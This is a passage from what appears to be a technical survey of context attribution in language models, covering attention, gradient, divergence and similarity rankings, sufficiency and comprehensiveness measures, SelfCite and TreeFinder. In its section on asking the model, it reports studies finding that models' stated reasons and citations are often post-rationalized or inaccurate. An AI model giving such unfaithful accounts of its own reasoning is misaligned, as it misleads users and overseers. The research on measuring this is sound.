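where the sum runs over all heads h, and a(h, s) is the attention weight that head h puts on piece s, added up over the tokens of s and averaged over the tokens of the answer. Suppose a model has only two heads. The first puts 0.6 on C1 and 0.1 on the distractor E, and the second puts 0.1 on C1 and 0.6 on E. The plain average is 0.35 for both pieces. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, C1 scores 0.55 and E scores 0.15.

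AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations. It blocks attention to a random half of the tokens, records the probability of the stored answer, and repeats this for many examples. It adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the unblocked tokens correlate as closely as possible with the logits of the recorded probabilities. AT2 learns one set of coefficients per model and reuses it for every later answer, whereas ContextCite fits new weights for each answer. Training took 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers at 32 ablations each. After training, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

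Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry checked the rankings with the two measures from the ContextCite study, the top-k drop (with k = 5) and the linear datamodeling score. They used two small open models on news summaries and three question-answering data sets. AT2 beat both average attention and a gradient method on both measures, and it performed about as well as a surrogate fitted to many ablations of the same answer. These results held even for Phi-3.5-mini, on which average attention did very poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

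Both measures test removal. The closest thing to a keep test was an experiment on HotpotQA that kept only the k passages AT2 scored highest and had the model answer again. The new answers were better than those from the full context or from passages chosen by average attention or by a surrogate with 32 ablations. This shows that AT2 finds useful passages. But the experiment compared the new answers with the correct ones, not with the model's original answers, so it counted a run as a success when the shorter context corrected a mistake, which a keep test would count as a failure to recover the original answer.

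Attention could also break ties that ablation can't. In the Orlo example, the model's attention heads may well weight A1 and A2 differently, so an attention ranking would usually place one above the other, though no deletion could confirm that order. Because AT2 scores each piece separately, A1 and A2 could still take the top two places and leave out the month.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. The pieces are regions of the image, and a model with 32 layers of 36 heads provides 1,152 attention features for each region. The estimator learns only from examples in which the model's final answer was correct, so anyone using it to explain a wrong answer would be applying it outside the conditions it was trained for.

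### Gradients and shifts in the model's predictions

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. A single backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all the pieces. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that uses gradients in two steps.

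MIRAGE first finds the tokens in the answer that depend on the context. For each token, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities differ with and without the context. In the version that needs no labelled data, a token counts as context-sensitive if its divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer.

The second step traces each of these tokens back to the context. Suppose the model writes "March" with the context and would have written "January" without it. MIRAGE computes the difference p(March) − p(January) with the full context in place, then takes the gradient of this difference with respect to the numerical representation of each context token. Each context token's score is the length of its gradient vector. MIRAGE then cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens as the sources for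 "March".

Qi and colleagues compared these citations with human judgements on 1,144 examples in five languages. Using the top 5% of context tokens, MIRAGE's citations matched the annotators' judgements 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after calibration on 142 labelled examples. A separate 11-billion-parameter model, used with machine translation to classify whether each document supported the answer, reached 84.2%. MIRAGE therefore did well for a method that needs no second model. But the annotators judged only whether a document supported the answer, so the comparison doesn't test whether the document contributed to the model's producing it.

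Gradients may not predict the effects of deletions well. Deleting a sentence is a large change, and Liaw and colleagues note that extrapolating from a tiny change can underestimate the effect of a large one. Copies make this worse, because with A2 in the context, a slight change to A1 should hardly affect the probability of "March". The gradient for A1 would then be small for the same reason that its leave-one-out score is zero. The gradient method that AT2 outperformed was simpler than MIRAGE, so that comparison is only indirect evidence.

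Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, score each sentence by deleting it and measuring how far the model's predictions shift. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 bit. A sentence's score is the sum of these divergences over the tokens of the stored answer.

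This method is leave-one-out with a different measure of change, so it needs just as many runs. Contexts in MuSiQue average 94 sentences, so it takes more runs there than ContextCite with 32 ablations but fewer than ContextCite with 256.

The change of measure matters for the ranking because the divergence covers all possible next tokens, not only the one in the answer. Suppose the model gives "March" and "June" a probability of 0.5 each, and after a deletion it gives "March" and "May" 0.5 each. The log-probability of "March" hasn't changed, but the divergence is half a bit. The divergence is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether a deletion made the answer more or less likely. If deleting E raised the probability of "March" from 0.6 to 0.9, E would get the same score as a sentence whose deletion lowered it from 0.9 to 0.6. The ordinary leave-one-out score would be negative for E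 and positive for the other sentence. A top-k set chosen by divergence can therefore include sentences that made the answer less likely, even though the set is meant to reproduce that answer.

Li and colleagues checked the ranking against the sentences that the data sets mark as evidence. The top-ranked sentence was marked as evidence about 10.7% more often, on average, than with earlier methods including MIRAGE and ContextCite. Only the top sentence counted, so a method that always found C1 and never found A1 would get a perfect score.

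This can hide whether the top-ranked sentences include every fact the question needs, as two of their examples show. One question asks for the birth date of the person who was part of the pop group Ratata. The sentence giving Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64, the title "Ratata (band)" came second at 0.24, and the sentence saying that Scocco fronted the group scored only 0.11. A reader given only the top two therefore couldn't connect the date with the question. Other sentences in the context also linked Scocco to Ratata, and the stored answer gave his name before the date, so either may explain the low score. The other question asks where the company that owns a grocery chain has its headquarters. The sentence naming the city scored 6.73 and the sentence naming the owner scored 6.14, so the top two include both necessary facts.

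When every sentence scores close to zero, Li and colleagues recommend reporting that the model used no evidence from the context. They suggest a cut-off of 0.02 bits and attribute such scores to the model answering from memory or to irrelevant passages. But redundancy can also produce near-zero scores, as it would in the Orlo example, where the answer depends entirely on the context. MIRAGE's first step avoids mistaking redundant evidence for unused evidence because it removes the whole context at once.

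They also used the divergence to locate the attention heads that respond most to deleting the top sentence, and found most of them in the later layers of Qwen and Gemma models. But AT2's largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini and spread across all layers of two other models. Heads used to rank pieces by attention therefore probably need to be selected separately for each model.

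### Text similarity

Ranking by similarity doesn't require running the language model. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Embedding methods turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which can detect a paraphrase with no words in common.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, tested both against leave-one-out on questions with several correct answers. Each pool of documents had exactly two that contained correct answers, each with a different correct answer, and the rest were distractors. In one version, the distractors came from searches for unrelated questions. In the other, they came from a search for the same question and were on topic but contained no correct answer.

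The score for each ranking is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen document that contains the answer ranks above a randomly chosen distractor. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

| Ranking | 24 documents, unrelated distractors | 3 documents, same-question distractors |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | close to 1 | 0.444 |
| Cosine similarity to the question | close to 1 | 0.484 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.829 | 0.876 |

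Similarity looks better than leave-one-out when the distractors are unrelated, but it does no better than chance when they are on the same topic, while leave-one-out performs about as well as before. Pool size doesn't explain this, since leave-one-out still scored 0.824 with 24 documents and same-question distractors. Similarity to the question reflects what a document is about, so it separates the relevant documents from the rest only if the rest are about something else. In the Orlo example, C1 and E differ only in the company name and the month. Neither company's name appears in the question, which refers to Venn only as Orlo's owner, so E matches the question as well as C1 does.

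For any ranking method, a test with unrelated distractors is much easier than real use, because the documents in a real retrieval system all come from a search for the same question.

The same study includes an experiment that comes closer to testing sufficiency. Some documents in the pools repeat answers found in others, and the experiment measures what share of the intended answers the top-ranked documents contain between them. Either copy of an answer counts, so a method isn't penalised for which one it picks. Across 1,200 conditions, the documents that leave-one-out ranked highest covered 0.792 of the answer set, 0.144 more than a random ranking. ContextCite beat random by 0.105. BM25 scored 0.014 below random, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

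A random ranking must therefore have covered about 0.648, so leave-one-out achieved roughly two fifths of the possible improvement. That is better than the Orlo example suggests, where copies reduce every leave-one-out score to zero. Real copies are rarely perfect substitutes, so deleting one may still lower the probability a little. But the test only checks whether the chosen documents contain the answer, and doesn't run the model on those documents alone. Each answer can also be found in a single document, so the test gives little evidence about questions like Orlo's, which need two facts together.

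Deleting a document also moves all the later text forward, which could change the model's predictions regardless of the document's content. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with neutral text of the same length in place of the deleted document. The gain in coverage was 0.134, against 0.144 with plain deletion. With both methods, the measured use of documents fell by about 7% for each doubling of the number of documents in the context (elasticities of −0.104 for deletion and −0.112 for replacement). The shift in position seems to matter little for these averages, though individual documents could still get different scores.

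Leave-one-out also made mistakes when a cut-off was used to decide which documents the model had used. The cut-off was set so that about 5% of unrelated distractors would score above it. When the model had written its answer freely from the pool, up to 37% of the same-question distractors scored above it, though some of these may have influenced the wording. When one fixed answer was used for all pools, the rate fell to about the intended 5%.

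Similarity to the answer is a fairer comparison than similarity to the question, because the answer contains the word "March" and the question doesn't. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared it with leave-one-out in a system that answers the same question several times and tries to show the model new evidence each time, so it needs to know which documents the model has already used. With leave-one-out scores, the answers together covered 1.4 percentage points more of the correct answers than when the system assumed that the model had used everything. Similarity scores gave no gain over that assumption. The difference is small. In another comparison, a language model judged which documents supported each answer, and the two methods agreed with it about equally well overall, but leave-one-out was better at identifying the main source.

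### Asking the model

The method that needs the least compute is to ask the model which pieces mattered. In question answering, this usually means asking for citations. Small models from 2023 often left them out. Qi and colleagues found that two models with 7 billion parameters gave no valid citation for 54.5% and 62.4% of their sentences. Newer models follow the format better, but Wallat and colleagues showed that a correctly formatted citation can still be post-rationalized, meaning that the model chose a source to fit an answer it had reached without using that source.

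Pawar and colleagues tested such self-reports most directly, in the advisor and risk-rating tasks described earlier. In the risk task, a model rates a prompt from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each prompt contains an ordinary request and three or four risky segments, such as an attempt to extract data or a request for illegal advice. They ran 100 cases per task on eight model configurations: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

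Every model named three factors in order of influence, using a prompt with instructions to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it. Models had to choose from a fixed list of names because, when they used their own wording, they described 86–93% of the factors differently when asked again. A factor's necessity score is the share of three trials in which changing only that factor changed the decision, and its sufficiency score is the share in which keeping only that factor preserved the decision.

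In the risk task, changing a factor meant deleting its segment, and a one-point difference in the rating counted as a changed decision. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| | Advisor task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| A factor left out had higher necessity than one named | 57.6% | 25.8% |
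| A factor left out had higher sufficiency than one named | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations are Spearman correlations over three items. Without ties, the correct order gives 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, and a random order averages 0. The models' stated orders were therefore more accurate than random ones, but often wrong. Correlations for single models ranged from 0.014, for Haiku 4.5 on necessity in the risk task, to 0.755, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on sufficiency in the same task.

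The lower half of the table probably makes the models look worse than they are, at least in the advisor task. It compares the weakest of three named facts with the strongest of 15 unnamed ones, and with only three trials per score, some unnamed fact will often score higher by luck. The rates are lower in the risk task partly because at most one active segment could go unnamed there. Comparing whole sets is more informative. In the advisor task, the three named facts had an average necessity of 0.584 and an average sufficiency of 0.264, against 0.561 and 0.261 for the three strongest unnamed facts. So the named facts were about as influential as the best of the others, but the models hadn't identified the top three.

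Self-reports did better in aggregate. Across the 18 client facts, how often models named a fact correlated at 0.903 with its average necessity. In the risk task the correlation was 0.690, and models named jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's safety rules) most often, although openly harmful requests had more effect on the rating. Asking a model can reveal a good deal about which kinds of facts generally affect its decisions, but its answer is less reliable for a single decision.

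More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which facts to name. In the advisor task, 76% of its responses without reasoning left out a fact with higher sufficiency than one it named, compared with 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The correlation between the order of the named facts and their necessity improved less steadily, rising from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort and then falling to 0.353.

A fact's measured necessity score also depends on how the experimenter changes the fact. In a separate check on two Claude models, replacing the first-named risk segment with one from a contrasting category changed the rating in 70.6% of trials. Replacing it with another example of the same risk changed the rating in 31.1%.

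These experiments tested each factor separately. Pawar and colleagues didn't give a model the three facts it named without the rest of the client's profile, so the results don't show whether those facts were sufficient together. They could be, even if each has a low sufficiency score alone, as with A1 and C1 in the Orlo example.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, reached a similar result without relying mainly on ablations. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a regression to thousands of choices to give each attribute a weight. An attribute's contribution to a particular choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options' ratings on that attribute. They treated the attribute that contributed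 most in favour of the predicted option as the driver.

Across four model families, each with and without extended reasoning, the regression predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the models named the driver in only about 61% of cases. When one of the four attributes was plainly irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, they named it in at most 0.3% of responses, so they weren't naming attributes at random. GPT-5-mini with reasoning named the driver 85% of the time in choices between public policies, and the weakest model did so less than half the time. Because the regression mispredicts a fifth of the choices, it may sometimes identify the wrong driver too, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the regression rather than in the model's account.

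## How is it measured whether the top-ranked pieces are enough?

Researchers ran keep and removal tests on text classifiers before they ran them on models that write their own answers. A classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, so the experimenter only has to track that label's probability. Most measures now used for language models are adapted from the classifier measures and have some of the same problems.

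### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put together a benchmark of seven data sets in which people had marked the words or sentences that justify each label. Researchers in this field call such a selection a rationale, whether a person or an attribution method made it. Let K be the rationale, N the full text, and v(S) the probability that the classifier gives its original label when it sees only S. DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures:

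- sufficiency = v(N) − v(K)
- comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without K)

Comprehensiveness is the result of a removal test, and a high value means that the rationale mattered. Sufficiency is the result of a keep test. It is the probability lost when the classifier sees only the rationale, so a low value is better, despite the name. In the Orlo example, {A1, C1} has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and {A1, A2}, which lacks the month, has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A negative value means that the classifier was more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text. Several later papers reverse the sign, so comparing numbers across papers requires checking the direction first.

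Both ideas come from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which also required a rationale to be compact, limiting how many words and separate stretches of text it could contain. Without such limits, the whole text trivially passes the keep test. DeYoung and colleagues instead fixed the length for each data set, keeping as many top-ranked words as people had marked on average. Since any single length is somewhat arbitrary, they also averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. This average is often called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

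They ranked the words by attention, by gradients and by LIME, which, much like ContextCite, fits a simple surrogate model to random ablations. As a control, they gave the words random scores and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the average sufficiency score on three of the data sets. Lower scores are better.

| Ranking | Film reviews | Fact checking (FEVER) | Inference between sentences (e-SNLI) |
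|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.014 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.112 | 0.136 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.097 | 0.122 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.122 | 0.487 |

Attention scored similarly on film reviews and fact checking, but it did much better than a random ranking on film reviews and no better on fact checking. On a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ, even the random ranking scored 0.005, which is almost perfect. The classifier was bad at those questions, and its output probably depended so little on the passage that nearly any selection of words preserved it.

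### The recovery ratio and the removal loss

A classifier may even predict the same label when it is given no text. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) studied a classifier that detects personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors and predicts "no attack" for an empty input. Annotators had nothing to mark in a harmless comment, and the resulting empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency on a reversed scale where 1 is best.

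Carton and colleagues therefore compared both tests with the full effect of the text, v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty input. Applied to a language model's context, this gives the two ratios from the Orlo example:

- recovery ratio = [v(K) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)]
- removal loss = [v(N) − v(N without K)] / [v(N) − v(∅)]

The four runs that Trinh and colleagues use provide all the numbers needed to compute the ratios, which Carton and colleagues call normalized sufficiency and normalized comprehensiveness. After normalization, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applied the measures to a classifier of court cases, using a fully masked text instead of an empty one.

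Carton and colleagues also clip both ratios to the range from 0 to 1, which hides some useful results. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.6 with the full context, 0.1 with none, and 0.9 with the kept pieces alone. The unclipped recovery ratio is 1.6, which shows that the rest of the context lowered the answer's probability. Clipping changes the ratio to 1, the same value it would have if the kept pieces alone gave the answer a probability of 0.6.

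The ratios also become unstable when the context barely raises the answer's probability. If the answer has a probability of 0.90 with the context and 0.88 without it, a shift of 0.01 in the keep run changes the recovery ratio by 0.5. An average over many questions can then depend mostly on the few where the model hardly needed the context. Reporting the size of the gain along with the ratios lets readers spot these cases.

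This scaling also doesn't make scores comparable between models that combine evidence differently. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Normalized AOPC* with two toy models that take four inputs. The first outputs 0.7 if input 1 or input 2 is present, plus 0.3 if input 3 or input 4 is present. The second adds the same amounts, but only when both inputs in a pair are present. Both models output 1 for the full input and 0 for the empty one, so dividing by that gap leaves their scores unchanged. Across every possible ranking of the inputs, the best average sufficiency was 0.325 for the first model and 0.65 for the second, where lower is better. Even a perfect attribution method would therefore look twice as bad on the second model.

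They solve this by rescaling each score between the worst and best values that any ranking could reach for that model and input. With more than about a dozen pieces, there are too many rankings to try, so they use a search that extends only the most promising ones. In tests on twelve language models, rescaling could change which models looked most faithfully explained. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models by unscaled averages.

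### Applying the tests to written answers

For a model that writes its answer, v(S) can be the probability of the stored answer under fixed-response scoring, or the share of newly generated answers that match the original. Either can be used in the two ratios. With fixed-response scoring, log v(S) can also replace v(S).

Using logarithms of probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves changes the result for any set of pieces that is only partly sufficient. Suppose the kept pieces raise the probability of "March" from 0.1 to 0.5, and the full context raises it to 0.9. The recovery ratio is 0.5 in probabilities but 0.73 in logarithms, because going from 0.1 to 0.5 is a fivefold increase and going from 0.5 to 0.9 is less than twofold. If removing pieces from the full context lowers the probability to 0.5, the removal loss is 0.5 in probabilities but 0.27 in logarithms. Studies that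 use logarithms therefore tend to find pieces more sufficient and less necessary.

Comparing new answers with the original requires a rule for what counts as a match, such as identical text, the same extracted name or date, or another model's judgement that the meaning is the same. The result also depends on whether the reference is the original answer or, as in the HotpotQA experiment with AT2, the correct one. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) uses the model's prediction on the full text as the reference, because the purpose is to explain that prediction.

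Carton and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy can rise while the probability it assigns to its original labels falls. On a reading-comprehension set, rationales that people had marked scored 0.85 out of 1 for sufficiency, meaning that the classifier assigned less probability to its original labels when given only the rationales. But it was correct more often than with the full text.

#### Thresholds and repeated runs

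The keep test needs a threshold for passing. Requiring an exact match with the full-context probability is too strict, since even an irrelevant sentence changes the probability slightly. If the model instead generates a new answer from the kept pieces, the threshold is implicit. Suppose the kept pieces give "March" a probability of 0.45 and each of the other eleven months 0.05. A model that always writes the most likely answer will still write "March", so the set passes, although its recovery ratio is only 0.44. It would fail if the test required a recovery ratio of at least 0.8.

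Many systems sample each token according to its probability, so the same prompt can give different answers. If the full context leads to the original answer in only 70% of runs, a keep test with one run would fail 30% of the time even if the kept pieces worked as well as the full context. One solution is to run the model many times with each context and compare how often it gives the original answer. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten runs and 5 with a hundred. Fixed-response scoring avoids the problem because it computes the probability of the original answer directly.

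The ranking may also vary between runs. Yuan and colleagues applied ContextCite to 69 correctly answered questions, once with 64 ablations and once with 128. The top-3 sets from the two runs had a Jaccard index of 0.38. The index is 0.2 when two sets of three share one member and 0.5 when they share two, so the runs typically agreed on only one or two of the three text blocks. A keep test on the top-3 set from one run is therefore weak evidence about the set from the other.

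#### Earlier parts of a long answer

Experimenters often test one statement of a long answer at a time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the probability of the statement given the context, the question and everything the model had already written. This is the right probability for explaining that statement, but the earlier text can contain evidence. Suppose the answer to the Orlo question begins "Orlo belongs to Venn" and continues "which opened its Lisbon office in March". When the experimenter scores the second part with only C1 in the context, the first part still gives the model the owner's name. C1 may then look sufficient by itself when it is sufficient only together with the first part of the answer.

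### The size of the set and the random control

The result can depend on k. If a ranking puts A1 first and A2 second, its top-2 set fails the keep test and its top-3 set passes. Averaging over several sizes avoids choosing one k, but the average describes the whole ranking rather than one set. The table compares two rankings of the Orlo pieces at all five sizes.

| Ranking | Recovery ratio, top 1 to top 5 | Average | Removal loss, top 1 to top 5 | Average |
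|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, C1, A2, C2, E | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 |
| A1, A2, C1, C2, E | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 |

The first ranking does better on the keep test and the second on the removal test, but no ranking of these five pieces does best on both. Recovering the answer with few pieces requires ranking one piece from each pair of copies first, while destroying it with few deletions requires ranking both copies of the same fact first.

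In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) found a similar split on real data. They compared eight attribution methods, some in two versions, on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Different methods had the best average sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, but the differences were small, with standard deviations across methods of 0.02 and 0.01. Zaman and Belinkov suspect that much of this variation is noise from the classifiers' reactions to text with parts removed. Those reactions also make it possible to game such scores.

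A random set of the same size is an important control, particularly when the context contains copies. In the Orlo example, four of the ten possible pairs are sufficient, so a random pair has an average recovery ratio of 0.4. Eight of the ten triples are sufficient, which raises the average to 0.8. A method whose top-3 set always recovers the answer therefore beats chance by only 0.2. The random set should also match the chosen set in total length, since three long passages can contain far more information than three short ones.

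Even a control of equal length doesn't account for the loss of text on the same subject. Yuan and colleagues point out this limitation in their work on visual documents, where the control masked random blocks covering the same area as the tested blocks. For questions whose evidence had copies, they also tried masking every block that contained a key string, without checking whether it stated the fact. This masked 3.1 times as much area as their usual method, and only 27.5% of the added blocks overlapped a known copy. If the model's answer changes after such a broad removal, the loss of related text may be responsible, and comparing with random blocks from elsewhere in the document can't rule that out.

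### Scores that combine both tests

The score that Chuang and colleagues use in SelfCite is the sum of the log-probability drop and the log-probability hold. As shown earlier, the term for the full context cancels, leaving

log v(K) − log v(N without K).

The score therefore compares the chosen pieces with the rest of the context. If the two ratios use logarithms, the score equals (recovery ratio + removal loss − 1) × the gap between the full context and no context. A set with a recovery ratio of 1 and a removal loss of 0 gets the same score as a set with those two values swapped.

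| Chosen set | Recovery ratio | Removal loss | SelfCite's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, C1} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {A1, A2} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {A1, A2, C1} | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| All five pieces | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| {E} | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |

The set {A1, C1} is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that it recovers the answer but wouldn't if either piece were removed. It gets the same score as {A1, A2}, which is insufficient. The score doesn't penalize surplus pieces, so {A1, A2, C1} and the entire context both get the highest possible score, even though {A1, C1} is enough.

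Carton and colleagues suggest detecting surplus pieces with fidelity curves, which show how fast each measure falls as a growing random share of the rationale is dropped. Dropping one member of {A1, C1} at random always reduces the recovery ratio to 0. Dropping one member of {A1, A2, C1} reduces it only to 2/3 on average, because the set still works if either A1 or A2 is dropped. The removal loss of that set falls faster, to 1/3. Carton and colleagues interpret a slow fall in sufficiency with a fast fall in comprehensiveness as a sign of redundancy. If both fall slowly, the set probably contains irrelevant material.

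#### Training a model with SelfCite

Chuang and colleagues used their score to improve the citations that a model writes, without human labels at that stage. They started with LongCite-8B, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that others had trained to cite sentences from long documents. For each statement in an answer, they sampled ten alternative lists of citations and removed duplicates, which left an average of 4.8 lists. They then kept the list with the highest score.

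They then trained the model to choose such citations itself. For each of 2,000 documents with a question, they took the original answer and a version with the same text but better citations, and used a preference-training method called SimPO to make the model more likely to write the second version. GPT-4o judged the resulting citations on five tasks. The F1 score in the table combines how fully the cited sentences supported each statement with how many of those sentences were relevant.

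| System | Citation F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 | 100.8 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| With the best of ten lists | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| With preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| With both | 79.1 | 94.7 |

On HotpotQA, choosing lists by the drop alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, by the hold alone to 67.0, and by their sum to 68.8. The sum worked best even though it can produce ties like those in the Orlo example. Such ties require one list that is sufficient but not necessary and another that is necessary but not sufficient, and a trained model may rarely propose both among its few lists for the same statement. GPT-4o judged whether the sentences supported the statement, which is corroborative attribution and differs from the training objective, so these results don't show that the new citations have more influence on the model's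 answers.

Not penalizing surplus pieces caused problems. Chuang and colleagues excluded lists of more than 384 tokens unless they consisted of a single sentence. For training, when the original citations were shorter than the improved ones, they also added random nearby sentences to the original citations so that the model couldn't learn simply to cite more. Without that step, the average citation grew to 152.9 tokens and F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below the score before training.

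#### TreeFinder

Pirenne, Lambrechts and colleagues, in *Contributive Attribution for Question Answering via Tree-based Context Pruning*, define the ideal attribution as the smallest set that passes both tests within a small tolerance. Their score gives the two tests separate weights:

α × [log v(N without K) − log v(∅)] + (1 − α) × [log v(N) − log v(K)]

A lower score is better. The first bracket is the part of the context's effect that remains after the removal, and the second is the part that the kept pieces don't restore. With α = 0.5, the score is half the difference between the full gap and SelfCite's score, so it ranks sets of pieces in the same order as SelfCite. With α = 0.25, the score puts more weight on sufficiency, so {A1, C1} scores 0.55 and {A1, A2} scores 1.65, which breaks the tie in favour of the sufficient set. The set {A1, A2, C1} still scores a perfect 0 because the formula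 doesn't include the size of the set.

The search method TreeFinder cuts the context into about six chunks and scores each one with two runs, one without the chunk and one with the chunk alone. It keeps the three best, cuts them into smaller chunks, and repeats the process until it reaches single sentences. Unlike TracLLM, it leaves the rejected chunks in the context for later removal runs. But it scores the chunks one at a time, so the final ranking has the weaknesses of both leave-one-out and single-passage tests. In the Orlo example, each of the five sentences, including E, scores 2.2 on its own.

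On HotpotQA, TreeFinder took 46.9 runs and 5.7 seconds per question, against 32 runs and 5.8 seconds for ContextCite and 293 runs and 25.6 seconds for TracLLM. The extra runs took little time because half of them used only a short chunk. TreeFinder's top sentences did worse than those of the other methods when the set was small, but better once it grew to four or five sentences. On two other collections of long documents TracLLM did better, and on a third the result depended on α. TreeFinder usually ranked the most important sentences higher than ContextCite did, except for the single most important one. This comparison favours TreeFinder because Pirenne and colleagues used a version of their own score to decide which sentences were most important. They tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

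They also found α hard to set, because one bracket can be ten times as large as the other. Setting α to 0, which leaves only the keep test, made the search twice as fast on HotpotQA and hardly changed the ranking.

### Why the criteria disagree

A keep test and a removal test can disagree even when every probability is exact. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved this for three common criteria of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a particular input. Two of the criteria are ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The third, infidelity, is the average squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict how the output changes after small sets of inputs are altered.

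Their proof uses a toy model that has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each of which scores every feature.

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
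| Second | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. The first has a perfect infidelity score because the infidelity test alters one feature at a time and the explanation's scores are exactly the leave-one-out scores. But its top two features are the worst of the three pairs in both the keep test and the removal test. Keeping only those two gives an output of 1 out of 20. So exact leave-one-out scores can produce a poor top-k set even in a model where they clearly distinguish the features.

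Shanklin and colleagues describe eight criteria that differ in which altered inputs the evaluator tries, which changes in the output count in the explanation's favour, and how the results combine into one number. They conclude that the criteria measure different quantities, so more accurate measurement wouldn't bring them into agreement. A list of important pieces can mean that the answer depends on those pieces, that they are enough to produce the answer, or that each score predicts the effect of a deletion, so an evaluator has to decide which of these claims to test.

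They argue that the decision should depend on what the explanation is for, and illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send to people they turn down. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But an applicant looking for an error to correct would want to know that correcting either of the first two factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

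The same reasoning applies to context. The set {A1, C1} passes the keep test, so it is enough for someone who wants to shorten a prompt without changing the answer. Stopping the model from repeating a false statement requires a set that passes the removal test, which {A1, C1} fails.

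## How small a part of the context is enough, and how is it found?

Larger sets generally pass the keep test more easily than smaller ones. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) notes that most studies therefore look for sets that are small as well as sufficient. Finding the smallest one for certain may require trying every subset, and a context of 30 sentences has about a billion. Search methods usually look instead for a minimal sufficient set, which fails the test if any one piece is removed. Checking that a set of ten pieces is minimal takes only ten more runs, one for each deletion.

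A minimal set is not always the smallest sufficient set. Suppose the Orlo context had a sixth sentence, "Venn, which owns Orlo, opened its Lisbon office in March." That sentence would be enough by itself, but {A1, C1} would still be minimal, because neither member is enough alone.

### Adding or deleting one piece at a time

The simplest search adds pieces in ranked order until the keep test passes. If the ranking starts A1, A2, C1, the result isn't minimal, because A2 isn't needed. Another search ignores the ranking and, at each step, adds the piece that raises the answer's probability most. But no single piece raises the probability of "March", so the first choice would be arbitrary and could even be E.

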